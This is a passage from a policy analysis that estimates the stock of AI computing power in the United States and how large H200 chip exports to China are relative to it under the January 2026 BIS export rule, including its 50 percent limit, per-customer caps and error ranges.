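The closest newer source measures electrical power rather than computing performance. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) maps AI data centres using their capacity in 2024 and announced plans up to 2030. The top three countries have 81 percent of the capacity, and the top ten have 93 percent. If the United States is one of the top three, which is very likely, its share must be below 81 percent.

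This suggests that AI data centres are more spread out than the 2025 dataset implies, in which the United States and China together have 88.5 percent of compute. But a country with older chips has a larger share of the power than of the compute, because Pilz and colleagues found that leading clusters did 1.34 times as much arithmetic per watt each year as the year before. Announced data centres may also never be built. The 74.4 percent therefore remains the best available figure for compute, although it was already old by the end of 2026.

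### Chips that are not yet running

After Nvidia records a sale, the server maker still has to build and ship the servers, and the buyer needs a data centre with enough power to run them. Epoch AI warns that installation alone can take weeks or months.

The best evidence on these delays comes from CoreWeave, whose estimated delay fell from three months to five weeks during 2025. The three-month estimate fits the company's presentations, which described a gap of that length between buying chips and earning revenue from them. The five-week estimate is based partly on the reasoning that chips for a quarter's expansion cost billions of dollars, which gives CoreWeave a strong reason not to buy them before a building is ready.

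At the end of 2025, chip makers outside China were selling about 4.4 million H100e a quarter. If 86.6 percent of sales went to the United States, that was 3.8 million H100e a quarter. A five-week delay between sale and installation would leave about 1.5 million H100e waiting and reduce the US total from 15.7 to 14.2 million. CoreWeave specialises in installing AI chips quickly, so five weeks may be too short for the average buyer. If the average delay were a quarter, 11.9 million H100e would be running.

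### Retired chips

Epoch AI expects an AI chip to last three to six years. With a three-year life, chips sold in 2022 would have gone out of service by the end of 2025. Nvidia's compute revenue that financial year was $11.3 billion. If all of it came from A100s at about $12,200 each, Nvidia sold about 930,000 chips, or 300,000 H100e. The US share would be a little over 200,000 H100e, which is less than 2 percent of the US stock.

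If chips lasted six years, every chip in the sales data would still be in service, and the US total would be about 14.2 million instead of 13.9 million. Including chips from 2020 and 2021, which the data omit, would raise the total slightly more, because those chips were fewer and less powerful.

Fast growth is the reason that the service life matters so little. If the total compute ever sold multiplies by *g* each year and chips last *L* years, the retired fraction is:

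retired fraction = 1 ÷ *g*^*L*

With compute tripling each year, 4 percent of all compute ever sold is out of service if chips last three years, and 0.1 percent if they last six. If growth slowed to 25 percent a year and stayed there, those shares would rise to 51 and 26 percent.

Some chips may have shorter lives. Tang and Tran report that American data centres are already decommissioning H200s, which implies a life of about two years for those chips. If every chip lasted only that long, 11 percent of the compute would be gone at the same growth rate. Epoch AI, by contrast, assumes that CoreWeave will retire no chips in 2026, because demand for older chips is still strong.

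### Google's and Amazon's own chips

The total depends far more on whether it includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves than on the choice between three and six years. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips provided about 27 percent of the compute that non-Chinese makers sold at the end of 2025.

Ownership data suggest a similar fraction for the whole stock. The five hyperscalers own about 60 percent of Nvidia's compute but 71 percent of all compute, and most of the difference comes from these custom chips, which Google and Amazon own entirely. If *c* is the custom chips' share of world compute, and Nvidia's chips make up all the rest:

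0.71 = *c* + 0.60 × (1 − *c*)

*c* = 0.275

The result is approximate because the equation leaves out AMD and Huawei and the 60 percent figure is rounded. Using 58 percent instead gives a result of 31 percent, and using 62 percent gives 24 percent.

If custom chips also make up 27 percent of US compute, leaving them out lowers the estimate from 15.7 million H100e to about 11.5 million. Chip exports to China would then appear 1.4 times as large relative to US compute, so an estimate that counts only Nvidia's chips can substantially overstate their share.

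About three-quarters of Amazon's Trainium2 chips are at two American sites, so the US share of Trainium chips is probably high. The location of Google's TPUs is much less certain because the 2025 dataset includes few of them.

### Adding up data centres

Another method starts with buildings. Satellite images show when a data centre and its cooling equipment appear, and company statements or permits may give its power capacity. Analysts then divide the power available for computing by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and network equipment:

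number of chips = computing power supply ÷ power per chip

An estimate of compute based on power must exclude the power used for cooling or lost in the electrical system. Pilz and colleagues assume that a specialised AI data centre in 2025 draws 1.10 times as much power as its computing equipment, so using the whole site's power would overstate its compute by about 10 percent.

This method identifies chips in a known place, so it avoids the problem of ownership. But Epoch AI's estimates for individual sites can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and few sites have good data. Its estimates for five of the largest American campuses in late 2025 are:

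| Site | H100e |
|---|---|
| xAI, Colossus 1 and 2, Tennessee | 550,000 |
| Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | 476,000 |
| Oracle, Stargate Abilene, Texas (September) | 250,000 |
| Amazon, Madison, Mississippi | 213,000 |
| Total | About 1.5 million |

That is about a tenth of the US total estimated from sales. The rest is in other large campuses and many smaller sites, so adding up well-documented data centres gives a minimum for US compute and cannot yet replace the estimate from sales.

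#### The CoreWeave check

CoreWeave publishes enough information to test the conversion between power and compute. It had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. Nearly all the chips it added in 2024 were probably H100s and H200s, so each needed:

290 megawatts ÷ 197,000 chips = 1,472 watts

Pilz and colleagues use a separate rule that gives almost the same result. They multiply an H100's own 700 watts by 2.03 to allow for the rest of the equipment and get 1,421 watts.

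In 2025 CoreWeave disclosed its power capacity, which grew to 850 megawatts, but not its number of chips. Epoch AI assumed that the company bought the same mix of models as Nvidia's other customers outside China, after allowing for installation delays. It then used the power needs of each model:

| Chip | Power per chip, with other equipment | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,472 watts | 679 |
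| B200 in a large system | 2,080 watts | 1,216 |
| B300 in a large system | 2,258 watts | 1,120 |

The 490 megawatts that CoreWeave added in 2025 would power about 247,000 chips of this mix. Adding the earlier chips brings the total to 497,000, or 781,000 H100e.

As a check, Epoch AI used the ratio of compute to power at Stargate Abilene, which had about 510,000 H100e and 590 megawatts in March 2026:

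510,000 ÷ 590 ≈ 864 H100e per megawatt

850 × 864 ≈ 734,000 H100e

The two results differ by only 6 percent, but both start from the same 850 megawatts, so neither would reveal an error in that number. The close match also seems to be partly luck, because the ratio from Abilene is surprisingly low. The site uses Blackwell chips, which should provide more than 1,100 H100e per megawatt according to the power figures above, but it may have had power for chips that Oracle had not yet installed. At 1,216 H100e per megawatt, the same check would give CoreWeave just over 1 million H100e, which is too high because about half of its chips are Hoppers.

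CoreWeave's revenue is a more independent test of the chip count. Epoch AI assumed that customers rented 80 percent of the chips at any time, at $2 an hour for a Hopper and $3 for a Blackwell. Its chip count then implies revenue of about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported. Although the rental prices are assumed, a large error in the chip count would probably have made the two revenue figures differ more.

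Epoch AI also estimates that CoreWeave had bought 852,000 H100e by the end of 2025, so about 8 percent of its compute was not yet installed. It gives the number of uninstalled chips as 79,000 GPUs, but its totals of 520,000 bought and 497,000 installed differ by only 23,000. The 79,000 may be in H100e. CoreWeave also has data centres in Europe, so even an exact count of its chips would not show how many are in the United States.

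## The 50 percent limit in the January 2026 export rule

Officials can apply the 50 percent limit without estimating total US compute, because the seller should know from its records how many chips of a given model American customers have bought. Those records are private, so every published figure for how many chips China could buy under the rule is an estimate.

### Which chips qualify

Chips qualify for case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just under the TPP limit, at about 20,900, while Nvidia's B200 is far above it, at 36,000. The bandwidth figure includes memory outside the chip's package, so a manufacturer cannot get under the limit by moving memory elsewhere on the board.

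The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, which US export rules list separately. BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for chips sent to China from a third country or sold to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also limits the policy to models that were on sale in the United States when it published the rule. A note from the law firm Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), concludes that chips designed solely for export are not eligible. The 50 percent limit would exclude them anyway, because it caps exports at half of American purchases, and Americans buy none of these chips.

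### What the limit compares

An exporter must give BIS evidence that its application meets this condition:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% of the TPP of the same product shipped to US customers for use in the United States

The American total is cumulative and runs from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the licence application.

The legal unit for the 50 percent limit is aggregate TPP, which is the measure used in the binding paragraph that BIS added to the regulations. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) also gives the limit in aggregate TPP, but Morgan Lewis writes that exporters may measure it in units or in performance. That reading has some basis in BIS's introduction to the rule in the Federal Register, which refers to the amount of "product" shipped.

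The unit would matter only if exporters could combine different products. Suppose American customers had bought 1 million strong chips with a TPP of 16,000 and 1 million weak ones with a TPP of 4,000:

| Way of applying the limit (invented figures) | Most strong chips that could go to China |
|---|---|
| Each product separately | 500,000 |
| Both products together, by TPP | 625,000 |
| Both products together, by units | 1,000,000 |

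The wording suggests that the limit applies to each product separately. The binding paragraph compares exports with American shipments of "the same advanced computing commodities" and identifies a commodity by its TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, link speed and peak power use. The H100 and H200 have different memory, so American purchases of H100s should not raise the limit for H200s.

News reports can make the limit sound much broader than it is. The Reuters report *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions*, carried by the Korea Herald, describes it as half of all chips sold to American customers, without mentioning that only sales of the same model count. According to CNAS, American customers had bought H200s and MI325Xs with about as much compute as 1.8 million H200s by January 2026. That is about an eighth of the estimated 14 million H100e running in the United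 States at the end of 2025, so exports of half that amount would equal about a sixteenth of US compute.

The amount of compute that China can buy under the 50 percent limit also depends on which chips the limit covers. If BIS applied the same percentage to Blackwell chips, the limit would be much higher. Nvidia had sold 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. If 85 percent of those went to the United States, China could buy about 1.3 million, with roughly 3.2 million H100e of compute.

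### What the wording leaves open

Several details could change the limit:

- BIS gives a start date for the American shipments but not for the exports. The sensible reading is that exports include everything sent so far plus the chips in the new application. Otherwise an exporter could use the full 50 percent again with each licence.
- The paragraph does not name whose shipments count. Morgan Lewis assumes that the American total covers only what the exporter itself has shipped. This matters if server makers apply for their own licences, because a company that sells few H200 servers in the United States would have a low limit. If each exporter could instead compare its own exports with all American purchases, several of them could together exceed 50 percent.
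- "End-use in the United States" may not mean that the chip is physically there. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) discusses the same phrase in another condition of the rule and suggests that chips abroad may count if they serve American users remotely.
- A version of the H200 with a different power limit could be a separate product on a strict reading, with its own American total. Exporters must explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch, but BIS does not state how large a change creates a new product.

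The limit is also a condition for favourable review, not an absolute ban. If an exporter cannot provide the certification, BIS returns to its presumption of refusal but can still make an exception. CNAS describes the rule as a statement of current policy, because the administration could change it or approve exports above the threshold.

### The 890,000 estimate

CNAS starts from an estimate that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s worldwide by the end of 2025. It assumes that 85 percent of them went to American customers, and applies the same percentage to AMD's MI325X, whose worldwide sales had as much compute as 97,000 H200s:

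- H200: 2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000
- MI325X: 97,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 41,000 H200-equivalents

The total is about 890,000 H200-equivalents. Doubling the AMD portion would raise the total by less than 5 percent.

CNAS includes only the H200 and the MI325X because they are the only models covered by both the export rule and the 25 percent tariff through which the government collects its fee. It assumes that the government will not license chips that bring in no fee. According to Mayer Brown, the tariff applies to two narrow bands. One covers a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 with a memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second, which fits the H200. The other covers a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 with a bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200, which fits the MI325X. The H100's TPP falls within the first band, but its memory bandwidth is too low.

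Without that assumption, CNAS estimates that China could buy 2.3 million H200-equivalents. H100s account for most of the increase. If 2.3 million of the Hopper chips sold worldwide were H100s, the same calculation adds about 980,000 H200-equivalents, bringing the total to almost 1.9 million. The remaining roughly 430,000 would have to come from other eligible models, such as AMD's older chips. CNAS's total is therefore the sum of separate limits for many products, and China could reach it only by buying large numbers of older chips.

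Saif Khan, a former White House technology official, told Reuters that the rule would allow about two million chips "like the H200". He did not explain the figure in the report, but it is much closer to the estimate for all eligible chips than to the estimate for the H200 and MI325X alone.

### How reliable the inputs are

The estimate of 2 million H200s is the weakest input. Epoch AI estimates combined sales of H100s and H200s at 4.3 million, and CNAS infers the split from the H200's launch in the second quarter of 2024. But Nvidia continued to sell H100s after the launch, so the date alone does not determine how many of the 4.3 million were H200s.

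Small differences in the assumed split can change the limit a lot. Using Epoch AI's data, IFP estimates that 791,000 Hopper chips were sold in the third quarter of 2024, when H200 shipments were growing. If three-quarters of those chips were H200s instead of one-quarter, worldwide H200 sales would be almost 400,000 higher and the limit would be about 170,000 higher.

The 85 percent comes from the 2025 dataset of large AI clusters. The dataset's age matters less here than it does for total US compute, because most H200 sales were before or soon after its March 2025 cut-off. However, the figure covers all chips together, and the share of H200s that went abroad may be higher or lower. Because the dataset's coverage is uneven, the true US share of compute outside China could be anywhere from about 76 to 93 percent.

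This table shows the H200 limit under different assumptions:

| H200s sold worldwide | 75% in the US | 85% in the US | 93% in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 560,000 | 640,000 | 700,000 |
| 2.0 million | 750,000 | 850,000 | 930,000 |
| 2.5 million | 940,000 | 1.06 million | 1.16 million |

The estimate of 850,000 could plausibly be wrong by a third in either direction. Nvidia could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing its cumulative US shipments of the H200.

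The limit should change very little over time. IFP puts worldwide Hopper sales at 23,000 chips in the fourth quarter of 2025. Even if all of them had been H200s and 85 percent had been sold in the United States, they would have raised the limit by fewer than 10,000 chips. A large new American order for H200s would raise it faster, because the limit rises by one chip for every two that American customers buy.

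### The one million estimate

IFP estimates that the rule would allow exports of 817,000 to one million chips. For the lower figure, IFP uses the same method as CNAS with slightly different inputs. It assumes that about half of the 4.3 million Hopper chips were H200s and that 75 percent of those H200s were in the United States. The 50 percent limit would then allow 787,500 H200s, plus about 29,600 MI325Xs.

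The 75 percent figure is probably too low for this purpose. It is the US share of the world's AI compute, including China's, but Nvidia could not legally sell H200s to China during the period. The US share of compute outside China, about 87 percent, is a better match. With that share, IFP's estimate of H200 sales would give a limit of about 910,000.

IFP's upper figure of one million allows for the possibility that Nvidia sold more H200s than Epoch AI's data suggest, or that more of them are in the United States. If IFP's sales figures are correct, the US share would have to be about 92 percent for the combined limit to reach one million.

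The CNAS and IFP estimates are not independent, because both use Epoch AI's total for Hopper sales, infer the H200's share from when it began to ship, and rely on similar location data. Their agreement shows only that the remaining differences between them have little effect on the result. An error in Epoch AI's total would skew both estimates in the same direction. The IAPS policy brief *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* also gives 890,000 but adds no calculation of its own. It describes the American purchases behind the figure as one year's sales, whereas CNAS counted all sales since launch.

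US officials may have had better data. The Business Times' *US mulls capping Nvidia H200 sales at 75,000 per Chinese customer*, a Bloomberg report from early March 2026, cites unnamed sources who said President Trump's team had earlier set an upper bound of one million chips. If officials calculated this as half of American purchases, the American total would be about 2 million chips, but officials may have just chosen a round number.

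US officials had approved almost 900,000 accelerators for export by May 2026. If nearly all of them were H200s and BIS applied the limit to the total, American customers must have bought almost 1.8 million H200s. That is slightly above the 1.7 million in CNAS's calculation and well above the 1.6 million in IFP's. This inference fails if the approvals included many weaker chips, or if BIS checked each licence against the limit separately.

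### Limits per customer

The rule contains no limit for individual buyers, but BIS can add conditions when it grants a licence. In March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026), officials were discussing a limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company. AMD's MI325Xs would count towards the same 75,000. The Business Times adds that Alibaba and ByteDance had each told Nvidia they wanted more than twice that many chips.

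By August the reported limit was higher. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* cites the *Financial Times* for a limit of 100,000 chips per company. It also reports that Washington had licensed about ten companies by May.

A limit per customer restricts total sales only if there are few customers. If ten companies could each buy 75,000 chips, they could buy 750,000 in total, which is below both CNAS's and IFP's estimates of the 50 percent limit. If each could buy 100,000, the total would be one million, and they might reach the 50 percent limit first. On CNAS's estimate, nine companies buying 100,000 chips each, or twelve buying 75,000 each, would slightly exceed that limit.

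The smaller allowance would therefore have made the 50 percent limit almost irrelevant unless BIS approved more buyers. Under the larger one, ten full allowances would comply only if American customers had bought at least 2 million H200s, so the exact number of American purchases matters. Neither limit had much effect in 2026 because Chinese authorities admitted only a small fraction of the licensed chips.

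### Who can check a certification

Under the rule, BIS will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of an exporter's certification by any method it considers appropriate. Exporters must report how many units they have shipped for use in the United States and, under BIS's general recordkeeping requirement, keep records for five years. Morgan Lewis advises companies to track American and Chinese shipments of each model so they can show they are within the limit.

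Of the two quantities the limit compares, exports to China are easier to verify. BIS knows what it has licensed, and exporters file an electronic declaration for each shipment. Shipments must also stop in the United States, which Tom's Hardware says creates a logistics trail for customs and Commerce Department inspectors. An independent American laboratory must certify the specifications of each shipment, but it may test only a sample, and it does not check whether the total is within the 50 percent limit.

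American purchases are harder to verify because Nvidia may know only where the final buyer has its headquarters. Counting by headquarters would include American-owned chips abroad and overstate the limit. BIS could compare Nvidia's figures with the server makers' sales records and ask the largest cloud companies how many H200s they have installed at each American site. A few companies own most of the chips, so BIS could cover much of the total with few requests.

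Customs records should identify some of the H200s intended for domestic use, because importers can claim an exemption from the 25 percent tariff for chips going to American data centres. But the tariff began on 15 January 2026, after American customers had bought most of their H200s.

CNAS calls the rule's safeguards almost entirely unenforceable, but its detailed objections concern other conditions, such as keeping the Chinese military from using the chips remotely. The volume limit should be easier to enforce, because American companies and their suppliers hold most of the necessary records. But Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that the limits might be hard to enforce, citing the other ways Chinese companies obtain chips and the US government's transactional approach to exports.

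BIS may lack the staff or political support for thorough checks. Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall* cites Bloomberg's reporting that the agency had lost almost a fifth of its licensing staff. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people said Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed employees to approve H200 sales faster. Mayer Brown expected the agency to receive at least $10 million for enforcement related to advanced chips, but Congress intended that money for enforcing restrictions on who uses the chips and for what purpose.

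BIS's paperwork estimate also suggests that it did not plan for detailed submissions. It expected the rule to add 100 applications a year and 28.3 hours of work for applicants in total. That is about 17 minutes per application, far less than it would take to trace 1.7 million chips to their final locations.

People outside the government cannot repeat any of these checks because BIS does not publish licence applications. They can only compare reported approvals and sales with estimates like those from CNAS and IFP to see whether the reported figures are plausible.

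### Changes since January 2026

The 50 percent limit appears to be unchanged. The Federal Register entry for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule listed no corrections as of August 2026, but BIS could change the policy through a later rule rather than a correction. Global Trade Alert's *BIS eases license review policy for certain advanced computing exports to China* (2026) lists the policy as in force, but its entry dates from the day after the rule took effect.

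Published accounts of the November 2026 BIS rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies do not mention any change to the 50 percent limit. Nvidia decided that month to stop shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, which did not change the limit but left few exports for it to restrict.

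## Calculating the share and its margin of error

Five inputs go into the share of domestic compute:

share = (exported chips × compute per chip) ÷ (worldwide compute × fraction in the United States × fraction in service)

The share is the compute exported divided by the US stock of compute. An H200 has the same peak rate as an H100, so 100,000 exported H200s count as 100,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). The percentages that follow were calculated for this report from published inputs.

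### A simple version

The simplest calculation counts every chip sold as being in service. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, and 74.4 percent is the best-known estimate of the US fraction:

20 million × 0.744 = 14.9 million H100e

890,000 ÷ 14.9 million = 6.0 percent

CNAS estimates that the 50 percent limit would let China buy 890,000 H200-equivalents. If makers sold 10 million H100e in 2025, those 890,000 would equal 12 percent of US additions that year. They would also equal about 45 percent of a Chinese stock of 2 million.

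Actual sales were much smaller. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to October 2026 would amount to 80,000 H200s at $30,000 each or 109,000 at $22,000 each, which is 0.5 to 0.7 percent of the same US stock.

### Newer inputs

The 74.4 percent figure dates from March 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. If the US share was the same at the end of 2025, the US stock was then 14.4 million H100e.

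The US share of compute outside China is 72 ÷ 90, or 80 percent, rather than the 86.6 percent in the older data. China's 10 percent comes to 2.0 million H100e, close to the 1.9 million total for legal imports, Chinese production and smuggling.

US additions were probably larger than the simple version assumes. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world stock tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the 20 million H100e, or 13.3 million, were new that year. Of these, 9.6 million went to the United States.

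The same analysis estimates that 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025 if chips enter service one quarter after sale, or 12 million if they take two quarters. Epoch AI uses one quarter as its reference case. CoreWeave's delay is shorter, at about five weeks, but excludes the time chips spend with server makers. With a one-quarter delay, the fraction in service is 0.8 and the US total is 11.5 million H100e. The earlier figure of 13.9 million used the older location data and the five-week delay.

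A better estimate of the export price comes from *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a Russian-language ServerNews article that relays Reuters. It reports that Nvidia planned to charge Chinese customers about $27,000 per H200, depending on order size. At that price, $2.4 billion buys 89,000 chips, which is within the earlier range.

The right price for this calculation is what Nvidia receives, because prices on China's unofficial market include the resellers' markup. In October 2026, sellers there were asking about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year before, according to CNA. That is more than $112,000 per chip, which would imply sales of only 21,000 chips.

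### The resulting shares

| Denominator | Million H100e | Permitted maximum (890,000) | H200s in Hong Kong (600,000) | Nvidia's sales, quarter to October 2026 (80,000–109,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stock sold, end of 2025 | 14.4 | 6.2% | 4.2% | 0.6–0.8% |
| US stock in service, end of 2025 | 11.5 | 7.7% | 5.2% | 0.7–0.9% |
| US additions in 2025 | 9.6 | 9.3% | 6.3% | 0.8–1.1% |
| US stock sold, end of 2026 (forecast) | 37.4 | 2.4% | 1.6% | 0.2–0.3% |
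| US additions in 2026 (forecast) | 23.0 | 3.9% | 2.6% | 0.3–0.5% |
| China's stock, end of 2025 | 2.0 | 45% | 30% | 4–5% |

The numerator and denominator should count chips at the same stage. If exports include chips that Nvidia has sold but nobody has installed, the US stock should include such chips too. Dividing chips sold to China by chips running in the United States inflates the share by a quarter. Chips already running in a Chinese data centre, or a hypothetical batch once it is running, should be compared with the US stock in service.

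The figures for exports and US capacity should also cover the same period, so the 2026 forecasts are a better match for Nvidia's actual sales than the 2025 figures. Licensed shipments to China were still trivial in mid-July, and Nvidia's forecast for the quarter after October includes none. Its sales to China for all of 2026 are therefore probably close to the $2.4 billion from the quarter ending in October, or 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the computing capacity the United States added during the year.

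A comparison of stocks gives a higher figure because it includes earlier exports. Nvidia's official sales to China from 2022 to 2025 come to about 400,000 H100e, or 2.8 percent of the US stock at the end of 2025. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e raises the share to 7.4 percent. The uncertainty about smuggling alone, with estimates from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, puts the total share between 5 and 14 percent.

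China's own stock is the least certain denominator. In Epoch AI's dataset of large clusters, China had 15 percent of the world's cluster performance in May 2025. Applying that share to the 20 million H100e would give China a stock of 3 million, and the permitted maximum would be 30 percent of that stock instead of 45 percent. Leaving out smuggled chips reduces the stock to about 1.2 million H100e and raises the figure to 74 percent.

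### The effect of growth in US compute

The forecast for the end of 2026 assumes that the world stock grows 2.6 times during the year, from 20 million to 52 million H100e, and that 72 percent of it is still in the United States. Three ways of estimating the growth give similar results:

- The total compute of all AI chips sold grew 2.6 times in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The same growth over calendar 2026 would give 52 million.
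- Quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If additions rose from 13.3 million to 33.3 million, the stock would reach about 53 million.
- The largest cloud companies were increasing their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives 2.2 times as much new compute, and a stock of about 50 million.

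The first two methods use the same sales data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI gives a wider range of 2 to 3 times for growth in 2026. It also sees some signs that additions have slowed further, though the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

If the US stock doubles during 2026, the permitted maximum would be 3.1 percent of it at the end of the year, and if the stock triples, 2.1 percent. Both shares are well below the 6.2 percent of a year earlier, although the number of chips is the same.

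If exports stay fixed and the US stock multiplies by *g* each year, the share after *t* years is:

share after *t* years = share today ÷ *g*^*t*

With *g* = 2.6, the permitted maximum's share of the US stock halves about every nine months and would be below 1 percent by the end of 2027. For the share to stay at 6.2 percent through 2026, the maximum would have to grow from 890,000 to 2.3 million H100e.

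The speed of this decline depends on the unit. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for agentic inference, meaning running models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year in which compute grew 2.6 times. The inference measure accounts for memory and links between chips, which have improved most in the newest systems. If US capacity grew at the same rates, a fixed batch of H200s would lose 62 percent of its share in a year when measured in compute and 78 percent in inference capacity.

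### How errors combine

It is convenient to express the error of each input as a factor. An estimate of 100 that could be wrong by 1.3 times either way runs from 77 to 130. Suppose these are the ranges for the permitted maximum as a share of the US stock sold:

- 1.3 times for the number of chips that China may buy
- 1.2 times for worldwide compute
- 1.15 times for the fraction in the United States

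Multiplying the three factors gives 1.8, but all three estimates would have to be off by the full amount, each in the direction that moves the share the same way. This is unlikely if the errors are independent. The usual rule for adding independent errors is to square them, add the squares and take the square root. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the same rule works here on the logarithms of the factors:

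√((ln 1.3)² + (ln 1.2)² + (ln 1.15)²) = √(0.069 + 0.033 + 0.020) = 0.35

e^0.35 ≈ 1.4

The share of 6.2 percent therefore has a range of about 4.4 to 8.8 percent. Measuring the stock in service adds another uncertain input. If the fraction in service could be wrong by a factor of 1.2, the combined factor rises to about 1.5, and the 7.7 percent share has a range of roughly 5 to 11 percent.

The widest range affects the combined factor most because the rule squares each error. Knowing the US fraction exactly would reduce the combined factor only from 1.42 to 1.38, while knowing exactly how many chips China may buy would reduce it to 1.26.

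#### When errors are not independent

The three ranges are judgements, and the one for worldwide compute depends on how independent the errors in Epoch AI's estimates are. Epoch AI says most of its intervals for individual chips and quarters extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Most of the world's stock was sold in the last eight quarters. If those quarters were equal in size and their errors independent, high and low estimates would largely offset each other, and the total would be accurate to within a factor of about 1.15. But an error in the assumed price of a chip can affect every quarter in which Nvidia sold it. If all the errors were shared, the total would be as uncertain as the estimate for a single quarter. The factor of 1.2 used here is between these extremes, and nearer the lower one because the combined count of Hopper and Blackwell chips was only about 2 percent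 below Nvidia's own figure.

Epoch AI faced the same problem in estimating smuggling. It divided 2025 into the periods before, during and after the US restriction on the H20, and simulated the resale market in each. Separate random draws for the three periods would have made the year's total look too certain, so the researchers multiplied all three by a shared random factor. If three equal periods were each uncertain by 30 percent, the total would be uncertain by about 17 percent with independent errors and by 30 percent with fully shared errors.

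### Errors that cancel

An error in the assumed prices of Nvidia chips partly cancels out in the share when analysts use the same prices to estimate both the exports and the US stock. If every assumed price is 10 percent too high, the true numbers of exported chips and of Nvidia chips in the United States are both 10 percent larger than estimated.

The cancellation is incomplete because other companies' chips are also in the denominator. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes just over 60 percent of the world's AI compute to Nvidia. If the American fraction is 60 percent and estimates for other makers are correct, the share changes by:

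1.10 ÷ (0.60 × 1.10 + 0.40) = 1.04

The 10 percent error in price becomes a 4 percent error in the share. If only the Hopper prices are too high, the share would be off by 8 percent, because Hopper chips make up only about a fifth of all compute and less of the error cancels. If Nvidia charged Chinese customers an unusual price in 2026, none of the error would cancel.

Estimating the share from Nvidia's revenue requires only the relative prices of the chips, not the general price level. The $2.4 billion of Hopper sales was 2.2 percent of the data-centre revenue that Mathur reports for the quarter. An H200 costs $27,000 and provides one H100e. A B300 in a large system costs about $43,000 and provides 2.53 H100e, so each H100e costs about $17,000. A dollar spent on H200s therefore buys about 63 percent as much compute as a dollar spent on B300s. If all the other revenue came from B300s, the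 exports were 1.4 percent of the compute Nvidia sold worldwide. This figure is approximate because data-centre revenue also includes networking equipment.

The location of chips can cancel in a similar way. The 50 percent limit depends on how many H200s are in the United States, and the denominator depends on how much of all compute is there. If the United States has the same fraction of H200s as of other chips outside China, a mistake in that fraction affects both halves equally. The permitted maximum is then half of the two eligible models' share of compute outside China, wherever in the rest of the world the chips are:

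0.5 × 2.1 million ÷ 18 million = 5.8 percent

This is a little lower than 6.2 percent because CNAS assumed that 85 percent of the H200s went to American customers, while the newer customs data imply 80 percent for all chips. The 85 percent figure may still be right for H200s, since Nvidia sold most of them before the US share fell.

Other errors push the share in the same direction. Epoch AI's model has 8 percent more Hoppers than Nvidia reported, which raises the permitted maximum, and 15 percent fewer Blackwells, which lowers the US stock. If both gaps remain in the inputs, correcting them lowers the maximum to about 830,000 chips, raises the US stock to 15.0 million H100e, and reduces the share from 6.2 to 5.5 percent.

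### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time shows how much each affects the result. The baseline is 7.7 percent, the permitted maximum as a share of US compute in service at the end of 2025, chosen because it depends on every input.

| Input | Plausible range | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|
| H200s sold worldwide | 1.5–2.5 million | 5.9–9.6% |
| Delay before chips are in service | Five weeks to two quarters | 6.7–10.3% |
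| Worldwide compute sold | 16.7–24 million H100e | 6.4–9.3% |
| Fraction in the United States | 63–83% | 6.7–8.8% |
| Service life of a chip | Three to six years | 7.7–7.9% |

The delay before installation is almost as important as the number of H200s sold, and has received much less attention.

The estimate for actual exports depends on the price and mix of chips rather than on the H200's worldwide sales. The price range of $22,000 to $30,000 alone makes the highest estimate 1.36 times the lowest. The mix has a smaller effect unless H20s made up a large part of the sales. If a quarter of the $2.4 billion came from H20s at about $11,400 each, the exported compute would fall from 89,000 to about 75,000 H100e.

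#### Measurement and definition

None of these measurement errors moves the share by as much as a factor of two from its lowest to its highest value. Differences in definition can easily do so, even when everyone agrees on the data. This table divides by the US stock sold at the end of 2025 except where it gives another denominator:

| Choice of definition | Lower share | Higher share |
|---|---|---|
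| Stage of export | 0.2–0.4% (delivered to large companies) | 14% (ordered) |
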